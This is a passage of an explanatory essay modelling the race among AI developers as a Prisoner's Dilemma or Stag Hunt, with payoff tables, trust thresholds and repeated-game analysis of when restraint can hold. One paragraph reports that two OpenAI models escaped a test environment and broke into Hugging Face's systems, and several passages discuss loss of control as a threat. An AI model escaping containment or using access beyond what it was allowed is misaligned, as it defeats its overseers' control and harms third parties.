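# The AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and whether a major incident could lead developers to restrain themselves together

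## The race between AI developers and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The AI race is the competition among a few companies to build the most capable AI systems before their rivals do. People at these companies often say that they would accept a slower pace if everyone kept to it, but that no company can slow down alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of this problem called the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each choose sensibly end up with a result that both dislike. If the model fits the AI race, goodwill among the companies will not slow it. Something would have to change what they stand to gain or lose, possibly a serious accident at one of them.

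### The developers and what they compete for

Three American developers led the field in late 2026: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta, SpaceX and several Chinese companies also train large models. Nobody has a safe lead, and commentators disagree about who is in front. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) described a race between Anthropic and Google, arguing that OpenAI has lost its easy access to capital. Eight days earlier, in *AI*, Parekh (2026) had described a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and noted that their best public models were tied on an independent index of capability.

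Developers' positions in the race also change fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) traces Anthropic's annualized revenue from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026, by which time it had passed OpenAI's. By the end of October, Anthropic's figure was $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), while OpenAI's was $50 billion that month (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). Much of the difference comes from business customers. By Pejic's figures, Anthropic receives 55% of what they spend on direct access to language models. A developer could presumably lose customers as quickly as Anthropic has gained them.

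Revenue matters partly because it pays for the computing power developers need to train the next model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The company's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, come to $900.9 billion. These commitments make slowing down more expensive, since Anthropic will presumably have to pay most of the bills whether or not it has a new model to sell.

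Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, studied the race between countries to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. They wrote that the winner might get influence over standards, new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage. Developers also expect AI to take over much of AI research. If it does, a lead of a few months could grow, because the leading developer could use its better model to build the next one sooner. A developer's first-mover gain is what it expects to win by racing against a rival that holds back, and the prospect of automated research makes that gain look very large.

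### Racing and restraint in practice

Racing means developing as fast as possible at the expense of caution. In practice, it comes down to fairly ordinary management decisions: when to start the next training run (the long computation that produces a new model), how many weeks to spend testing the result, how many people to put on safety work instead of the next product, and whether to keep to a planned release date when a competitor has just launched something better. According to The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released models within 72 hours in September 2026. If one of the four had taken another month for tests, it would have launched a month after the other three. The pressure also affects working hours. Abraham and colleagues cite Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks in order to win.

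A developer makes the opposite choice, restraint, when it slows or pauses development, or takes on costly safety work, and so moves more slowly than it would choose to on its own. An example is Anthropic's delay of its next training run in November 2026, an item in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

The words "than it would choose to on its own" are needed because some caution benefits the developer that takes it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued that developers spend far too little on safety even from a selfish point of view, and that spending more would increase their sales. A developer that agreed could spend more without a promise from anybody. The difficulty is with caution that hurts the company taking it and that its rivals can decline to match.

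### The game

The Prisoner's Dilemma began as an experiment. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, had a pair of people play the same game a hundred times for pennies. According to *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993), the two players would have earned nothing and 50 cents if both had always made the move that game theory predicts, and 50 cents and a dollar if both had always cooperated. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents, much more than predicted but well short of what full cooperation would have earned them.

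Albert Tucker, another mathematician, saw the game on Dresher's blackboard and made up the story that gave it its name. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, and both do worse than if they had stayed silent.

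In game theory, a payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. A strategy is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than the alternative, whatever the other player does. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing only its own choice.

For two developers there are four payoffs to compare, each with a traditional letter:

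- R (reward): both restrain themselves.
- T (temptation): a developer races while its rival restrains itself.
- P (punishment): both race.
- S (sucker's payoff): a developer restrains itself while its rival races.

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S.

An example with invented numbers shows how such an order could arise. Suppose that developers A and B share a market worth 8. If both race or both go slowly, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. Racing also creates a danger, such as an AI system that nobody can control, which threatens both developers no matter who causes it. Let the expected harm to each be 2 if at least one races. Then R is 4, T is 7 − 2 = 5, P is 4 − 2 = 2, and S is 1 − 2 = −1. A's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

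| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, because the first-mover gain of 3 is larger than the harm of 2. If B races, the danger exists whatever A does, so A gets 2 by racing and −1 by holding back. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and by the same reasoning for B. Both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each if both had held back.

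As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs, so trust does not help. Even if A were certain that B would keep a promise to slow down, A would still prefer the 5 from racing to the 4 from slowing down.

Real developers are not equal, and they do not all worry to the same degree. That does less to rescue them than one might hope. Let B put the harm at 4 instead of 2, and leave A as before. B's payoffs become 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing against a restrained A, 0 if both race, and −3 for holding back alone. B now has no wish to exploit A and would gladly match A's restraint. But B can work out that A will race anyway, and 0 is better than −3, so B races too. One developer with the wrong payoffs is enough to set both of them racing. (If A also put the harm at 4, the game would be a Stag Hunt, in which restraint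 is the best reply to restraint.)

With more than two developers, the outcome also depends on how many must hold back to remove the danger. Suppose three out of four are enough. One developer's restraint then makes a difference only if exactly two others hold back. If fewer do, the danger remains either way, and if more do, it is already gone. Overgrazing of a common pasture follows the same logic, since every farmer would like the others to keep their cows at home. Partial restraint may help less with AI than with a pasture. Abraham and colleagues assume in their model that a single racer exposes everyone to the full danger, so in that model a slowdown that leaves out one capable developer does not reduce the danger.

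John Nash objected to the 1950 experiment on grounds that also apply to AI. He wrote to Flood and Dresher that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, because each player can respond to what the other did earlier. A player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever after. If nobody knows which round will be the last, two players who both follow this plan are in equilibrium, and they cooperate throughout. Developers face the choice again with every new model, so a table with one choice per company leaves out the threat of retaliation. It also leaves out the possibility that one round will settle the race for good.

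### How the industry describes its own position

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and the world has no technical or governance tools for deliberately pacing the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

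The list had 1,134 names on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on August 2. Many signatories are senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Support was uneven, though. thezvi reproduced an early count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, was notably absent.

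The signatories did not promise to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they want the option to pause later, not a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some signatories were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race deadly and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma".

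Calling the race a Prisoner's Dilemma goes further than the signatories did. They said that a developer who slows down alone ends up worse off (P > S), and they implied that a joint slowdown might be better than an unchecked race (R > P). A Prisoner's Dilemma also requires that a developer whose rivals had all slowed down would prefer to speed past them (T > R), which the signatories did not say. The companies do seem to suspect each other of this preference. According to the experts Nolan cites, they want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and bind every company at once. The testimony itself calls for some caution, since "we would stop if the others did" is a comfortable thing for a company to believe while it carries on. Still, the people describing the pressure feel it themselves, and hundreds of them work for direct competitors.

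### Where an incident comes in

A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An event like this could make every developer more cautious, because each runs similar tests on similar models and could have caused the same incident. Or it could set back only one company, which would lose customers and some months of work while its competitors used the chance to get ahead.

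Which of these happens depends on which payoffs the incident changes. In the example above, an incident that convinces both developers that the expected harm is 4 rather than 2 lowers T below R, so racing is no longer dominant. But an incident that costs A one unit of revenue whatever A does next lowers all four of A's payoffs by the same amount, so racing is still A's better move.

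## When the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma and when it is a Stag Hunt

In the example with two developers, racing stopped being dominant once both put the expected harm above the first-mover gain of 3. The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues uses the same comparison. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the gain from racing is larger than the harm, and a Stag Hunt if the harm is larger. The Stag Hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each will go for the stag if the other does, and for the rabbit otherwise.

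The Stag Hunt is also called the assurance game or the trust dilemma. Trust does not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a Stag Hunt both players would hold back if each were sure enough that the other would too. How sure they have to be depends on the payoffs.

### Gain against harm

The players in the RAND model are two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build the AI they are racing for, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Restraint here is fairly mild, since a country at the baseline pace is still building AGI, only with more care. The model has four quantities:

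- A is what the first country to build AGI gets.
- B is what the other country gets. It is positive, because a latecomer can still adopt the technology.
- x is the chance that a cautious country comes first against a rival that accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is the cost to each country if either of them accelerates. It covers uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and conflict between great powers.

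(A and B now stand for payoffs, not developers.) Two countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to come first.

Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, which are illustrative numbers and not estimates. Against a cautious rival, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the first-mover gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. In general it is (0.5 − x)(A − B). By accelerating, the country also brings the cost c on itself, which it would otherwise have avoided. The race is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma if

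(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a Stag Hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if c is the larger of the two. The table gives the four payoffs for a small and a large c.

| | Formula | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: race against a restrained rival | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 51 |
| R: both restrain themselves | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| P: both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 35 |
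| S: hold back against a racing rival | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 19 |

If a country's rival holds back and c is 10, the country gets 66 by racing and 60 by holding back too, so it races. If c is 25, racing gets it only 51, so it prefers to hold back.

The bottom two rows show why a Stag Hunt is still dangerous. A country whose rival is racing incurs c whatever it does. By racing too, it raises its own chance of coming first from 30 to 50 percent, which is worth another 16. The gap between P and S is 16 in both columns and doesn't depend on c, so mutual racing is an equilibrium at every c. Even if two countries agree that the race will probably ruin them both, each does better by racing as long as the other does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that a catastrophe all players share cancels out of their decision altogether.

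### How much trust restraint needs

Abraham and colleagues do not work out how confident a country must be in its rival before restraint pays, but the answer follows from their payoffs. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Racing is worth an extra 16 whether the rival races or not. It costs an extra c only if the rival holds back, because otherwise the danger exists anyway. On average, then, racing gains 16 and costs q × c, and restraint pays if

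q ≥ (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

This is the trust threshold. It is 16/25, or 64 percent, when c is 25, and 40 percent when c is 40. If c is below 16, the threshold is above 100 percent, so no amount of trust is enough and the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

How sure a country must be of its rival's restraint before holding back is more informative than the name of the game. At c = 17 the race is already a Stag Hunt, but a country would still have to be 94 percent sure that its rival would hold back. Merely crossing from one game to the other therefore changes very little. Restraint becomes more likely when the race is well past that point or when a country has good reason to trust its rival, and each can partly make up for the other. A greater danger lowers the trust required, though never to zero.

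### The probability of doom

The 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, draws a similar line on different grounds. It responds to two writers who think no agreement to stop could last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that breaking out of such an agreement would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash had argued that restraint makes sense only if one's P(doom), the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for everybody, is "well north of 50%".

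In the post's model, restraint means not building superintelligence at all, where superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. If nobody builds it, both sides get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gets W and the other gets −W. With probability p the builder loses control, and then both sides get D, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

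A side that builds alone can therefore expect (1 − p)W − p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss. That is better than 0, and the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as p is below

W / (W + |D|).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the line is at 50 percent, roughly where Ash put it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the line is at 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 percent.

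The harm of losing to the rival does not appear in this formula, and the post's author correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a side deciding whether to exploit a restrained rival is in no danger of losing to it. But fear of losing does raise the trust threshold. If W is 10, |D| is 90, p is 20 percent and the harm of losing is 10, restraint is the better choice once the rival is 44 percent likely to hold back. If the harm of losing is 50, the rival must be 71 percent likely to hold back. Even if Aschenbrenner and Ash are wrong about which game the race is, they may have a point about how hard mutual restraint is to achieve.

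According to the post, the heads of the leading companies already worry enough for an agreement to be possible. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that the risk is not zero. At 10 percent, much depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is, a ratio nobody has a way to measure. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer is exactly on the line between the two games and would hold back only if it were certain that its rivals would too. If doom is 99 times as bad, the developer would need only 9 percent confidence in its rivals' restraint.

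### Deadlock and Harmony

Two other games are possible if the payoffs are more extreme. In a Deadlock, both players would rather race each other than hold back together (T > P > R > S). Racing is dominant, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but neither player regrets the result. In the RAND model this happens only if acceleration does good instead of harm, which Abraham and colleagues consider implausible. It arises more easily in the post's model. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −4 (a small loss because the loser also benefits from the winner's AI), and doom is worth −90 but has a probability of just 2 percent. Two racing developers each expect about 1.1, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint. Developers who saw the race this way would turn down a joint slowdown even if they could verify it perfectly.

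In a Harmony game, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does (R > T and S > P), so developers would not need to trust each other. Neither model produces a Harmony game under its usual assumptions, because in both a single racer exposes everyone to the full danger. A developer that joins a race already under way therefore adds no danger and improves its own chance of winning. The post's model becomes a Harmony game only if doom is certain.

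Suppose instead that two racers are more dangerous than one. In the RAND example, if c is 25 when one country races and 45 when both do, P falls to 15 while S stays at 19. Restraint is then a country's best choice whatever its rival does, because the second racer adds 20 to the harm and gains only 16. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that would change their game. The post's author also accepts, in a reply to a reader, that Harmony becomes much more likely if both the winner's and the loser's AI can cause doom.

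Much depends on this assumption, and the right choice is not obvious. A single uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough to cause extinction, in which case a second would add no further harm. But two hurried projects create more chances for something to go wrong than one, and each pushes the other to hurry more. Smaller harms, such as criminals misusing the models, add up. For most of what could go wrong, a second racer probably makes things worse, though perhaps by less than it expects to gain.

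In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a model in which joining the race adds to the danger. Two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or to pause and make it as safe as possible. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state that wins has none. A pausing state may still win, so switching to racing gives up a chance of a safe outcome for everyone.

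The result depends on how bad a catastrophe is compared with a safe win. For two equally capable states, with the winner taking everything and little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these ranges:

- If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the race is a Stag Hunt.
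- Above 8.9 times, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a head start matters less when nobody knows how much capability is enough.

Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose that the leading state would win 88 percent of the time if both were equally careful, and that a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. By the same formulas, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from an accident. The laggard races whatever the leader does, because haste is its only real chance of winning. Trust doesn't help here either, because the leader would pause without it and the laggard would only take advantage of it.

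### The case for a trust dilemma

The models do not establish whether the harm is larger than the gain. Several authors argue that it is, from four premises, some stronger than others.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from what supporters of an American race believe, which is that superintelligence would give the first state that has it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. It argues that if this is true, the advantage that makes the race worth winning also makes it extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that sees such an advantage coming has reason to attack the data centers before the system is ready. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its owner if the owner lost control. And the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

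This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because the prize is so large. In the RAND model's terms, raising A also raises c. But the outcome depends on whether c rises faster than the gain from racing, and the argument does not establish that it does.

A second premise is that winning brings less than people expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a one-step lead in capability may not be enough to dominate a rival. A rival can also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centers. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the leader may pull far ahead, but it is also more likely to lose control of its AI.

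The third premise concerns the value of cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how it fits into their argument with a series of payoff tables, in which only the order of the numbers matters. They begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. They lower P to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, which include less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They then lower T to 3, level with R, to reflect doubts about a decisive advantage. Finally, they raise R to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

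Only that last change makes restraint strictly better than racing when the rival is restrained. If T and R are equal, racing is never worse than restraint and is sometimes better. The value of 5 for mutual restraint assumes international agreements that work, including joint safety research and ways to catch cheats, and few of these exist. The argument is therefore slightly circular, because it assumes successful cooperation as part of the reason to expect cooperation. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made a stronger case from the dangers, which they count only when both sides race. If a lone racer is dangerous too, as in the RAND model, T should fall further.

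The last premise is that the players can trust each other enough. Katzke and Futerman write that a state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back when mutual restraint is worth more relative to mutual racing, so checks on compliance can be far from perfect. In their example, the payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone, which makes restraint the better choice if the rival is more than about 11 percent likely to hold back. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, the threshold is 33 percent.

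In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not, and considers that as bad as losing control of its own. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States would go ahead. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would not build one. That much trust would be very hard to reach, whereas their other example requires almost none.

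Katzke and Futerman expect that states could check on each other, because a superintelligence project needs enormous data centers that are difficult to hide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state's own choice affects its rival's, since racing convinces the rival that it has to race too. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, a case they regard as unrealistic. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite opinion polls, open letters, the 28 countries that signed a declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. These show that more people are worried, but none is an example of a state slowing down.

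Roussel and colleagues also place Young (2025) among those who call the race a trust dilemma, but Young writes in *Who's Driving?* that the race may become a Prisoner's Dilemma without intervention. Young proposes turning it into a coordination game through a consortium whose members share their models, submit to random audits and lose access if they cheat. Sharing becomes more valuable as more members take part. This supports the idea that institutions could change the game, which is different from saying that developers are already in a Stag Hunt.

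### When the players differ

Most of these arguments assume that both players see the same danger. One unworried player is enough to make a worried one race, as the example with unequal fears showed. The trust threshold means that even two worried players can fail to restrain themselves. Suppose that both put c at 25, so each needs to be 64 percent sure that the other will hold back, but each thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that the other is worried at all. An unworried rival would certainly race, so the chance of restraint is at most 60 percent. Both therefore race because they don't know enough about each other, even though neither has misjudged the danger or wants to exploit the other. Abraham and colleagues similarly say that cooperation requires a shared assessment of the risk and ways to verify what each side is doing.

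Players may also value winning much more than in the examples. With c at 25, raising A from 100 to 180 doubles the first-mover gain to 32 and makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma again. Lowering x from 0.3 to 0.15 does the same by raising the gain to 28. Developers who expect AI to automate research, and so turn a short lead into a long one, have reason to think that x is low. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that winning could be as good as doom is bad, or better, since the winner might shape the whole future. The reader added that an executive might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. If winning were three times as good as doom is bad, racing would remain dominant until the probability of doom reached 75 percent.

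Finally, the loss may fall unequally. Abraham and colleagues mention that one country may be better than another at passing the risks on to others. In the game this looks the same as a disagreement about the danger, with c at 10 for one player and 25 for the other. But it is harder to fix, because new evidence can settle a disagreement, while a player that would really suffer less has no reason to change its mind.

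### From countries to companies

Most of this work is about countries. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), again models the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman also write about states, as do Roussel and colleagues and, mostly, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Young, however, includes private developers among the players, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies its payoffs to Anthropic and OpenAI as well as to America and China.

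The premise that survival comes first does not carry over easily from states to companies. A war between great powers or the end of a democracy would be a disaster for a company's staff and customers, but most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill its leaders too, so c depends a good deal on how seriously they personally take that possibility. Coming second is less frightening for a company than for a state, because nobody conquers a company that loses. This makes the first-mover gain smaller and favors restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and the free movement of staff between companies. That may hold for states, but it is hard to say the same of developers that launch models within days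 of one another.

There are also more than two companies. If a single racer endangers everyone, a developer has to trust all its rivals. With three rivals who decide independently, and the threshold still at 64 percent, it would need to be 86 percent sure that each one will hold back.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the race becomes more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not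 it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The RAND model has the same incentive, since P (the payoff when both sides race) is larger than S (the payoff for holding back while the other side races) however large the harm.

In this model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In the RAND model, a visible first move has a similar effect, but only in a Stag Hunt. Suppose one player restrains itself first, in a way it cannot secretly reverse. With c at 25, its rival gets 60 by following and 51 by racing, so it follows. With c at 10, the rival gets 66 by racing, so it races, and the player that went first is left with 34. Developers who say that none of them can slow down alone are therefore right if the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag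 Hunt, a developer could slow down first and expect the others to follow, provided they could see the slowdown and believed it would last.

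## Choosing speed over time: when rivals pace and when they race

In the models so far, each player chooses once between two options. Real developers choose again with every new AI system, can be more or less careful, and react to what their rivals do. When a model includes these features, restraint can survive even where a single round would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether it does depends largely on how soon each developer would notice that another had sped up.

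### How much safety to give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race that later work still uses. Several teams compete once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

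A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward its rivals and ranges from 0, when it does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But among n equal teams it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is

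1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer. More teams make it more dangerous, because each expects to win less often and so has less to lose from building something unsafe.

Now suppose every team's capability is public and the most capable team leads the second by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s and the enmity between teams is e, winning this way gives the second team a payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore deter the challenge only by keeping its safety level at or below Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster.

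The table gives the average risk of disaster for μ = 1, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row because a leader who sees a rival close behind gives up nearly all its precautions, and the extra caution of leaders who are far ahead doesn't make up for it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that information about rivals has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, so knowing more about a rival is not always harmful.

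Enmity is probably the easiest of the three quantities to change. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled a race in which every firm promises to donate part of its winnings to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. If firms pledge half the prize and regard a donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 works like one of about 0.63. The risk for two teams with public capabilities then falls from 67 to 49 percent.

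### Repeated rounds

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team sets its safety level once, so no team can punish a rival for cutting corners. Nash objected to the 1950 experiment because players who meet again can punish each other for defecting. One such punishment is the grim trigger, a plan to defect forever after the other player's first defection.

Two players who both use a grim trigger are in equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least

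(T − R) / (T − P),

a condition that *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) uses for an experiment with people and AI partners. T − R is what a player gains by defecting once, and T − P is how far its payoff drops when the punishment starts. In the first example with two developers, T was 5, R was 4 and P was 2, so the threshold is one third. If there is always a 50 percent chance of another round, steady restraint is worth 8 in total and defecting is worth 7.

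Restraint requires that both players care enough about later rounds and that neither knows which round is the last. If they know, both race in the last round because there is no later punishment to fear. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can then change the last one, so they race there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

This argument is weaker for AI because a developer that expects the next model to settle the race has little reason to fear what its rivals will do afterward. Abraham and colleagues built a repeated version of their game to account for this. In each round, both countries choose between restraint and racing. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, and they collect that round's income from ordinary AI and continue to the next round. With probability 1 − p, it arrives, the payoffs of the one-shot game apply, and the game ends.

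The income in a round without AGI is C for each country if both hold back, D for each if both race, and F for a country that races alone. Restraint under a grim trigger is then an equilibrium if

c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p) × (0.5 − x)(A − B) + p × (F − D).

The left side is the harm to a country from starting a permanent race, which consists of the shared danger c and the lower income in every round until AGI arrives. The right side is what the country gains before its rival reacts, which is better odds if AGI arrives in that round and extra income if it does not.

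We keep the earlier first-mover gain of 16 and c of 10, which made the single round a Prisoner's Dilemma, and set C to 5, D to 4 and F to 9.

| Chance of AGI in each round | Keep to restraint | Break it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 65 | 64.5 |
| 80% | 61.3 | 64.8 |

Restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below about 53 percent. It depends entirely on the threat of punishment, since a country that expected no reaction would always race. Most of that threat comes from the danger of a race and little from lost income. If C, D and F were all zero, restraint would still hold at any chance up to 62.5 percent. A country that breaks the agreement benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before the rival responds, but it is certain to bring on the danger of a race.

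A round in this model lasts as long as a rival takes to notice and respond. If that takes a month, AGI is unlikely to arrive within any one round, and restraint is fairly easy to sustain. Developers may race if it takes two years, even though the technology and the danger are the same.

The assumption that C is larger than D, meaning that two cautious countries earn more from ordinary AI than two racing ones, is questionable. Abraham and colleagues need it for their conclusion that cooperation is stable when AGI is far off. But developers' revenues have grown very fast while they raced, and customers pay for better models. If C is 4 and D is 5, and the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round, restraint is worth 96 and breaking it about 100. A long wait then makes restraint harder, because the players give up income in every round. Abraham and colleagues also keep the chance of AGI fixed, which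 they list among their model's limitations. If the chance rises as the technology improves, the players may reach a round they expect to be nearly the last, and the earlier argument about a known ending starts to apply.

### A safety threshold that moves

The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia did away with rounds altogether. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The model has three other parts:

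- A safety threshold marks how much capability safety research and institutions can cope with. It advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.
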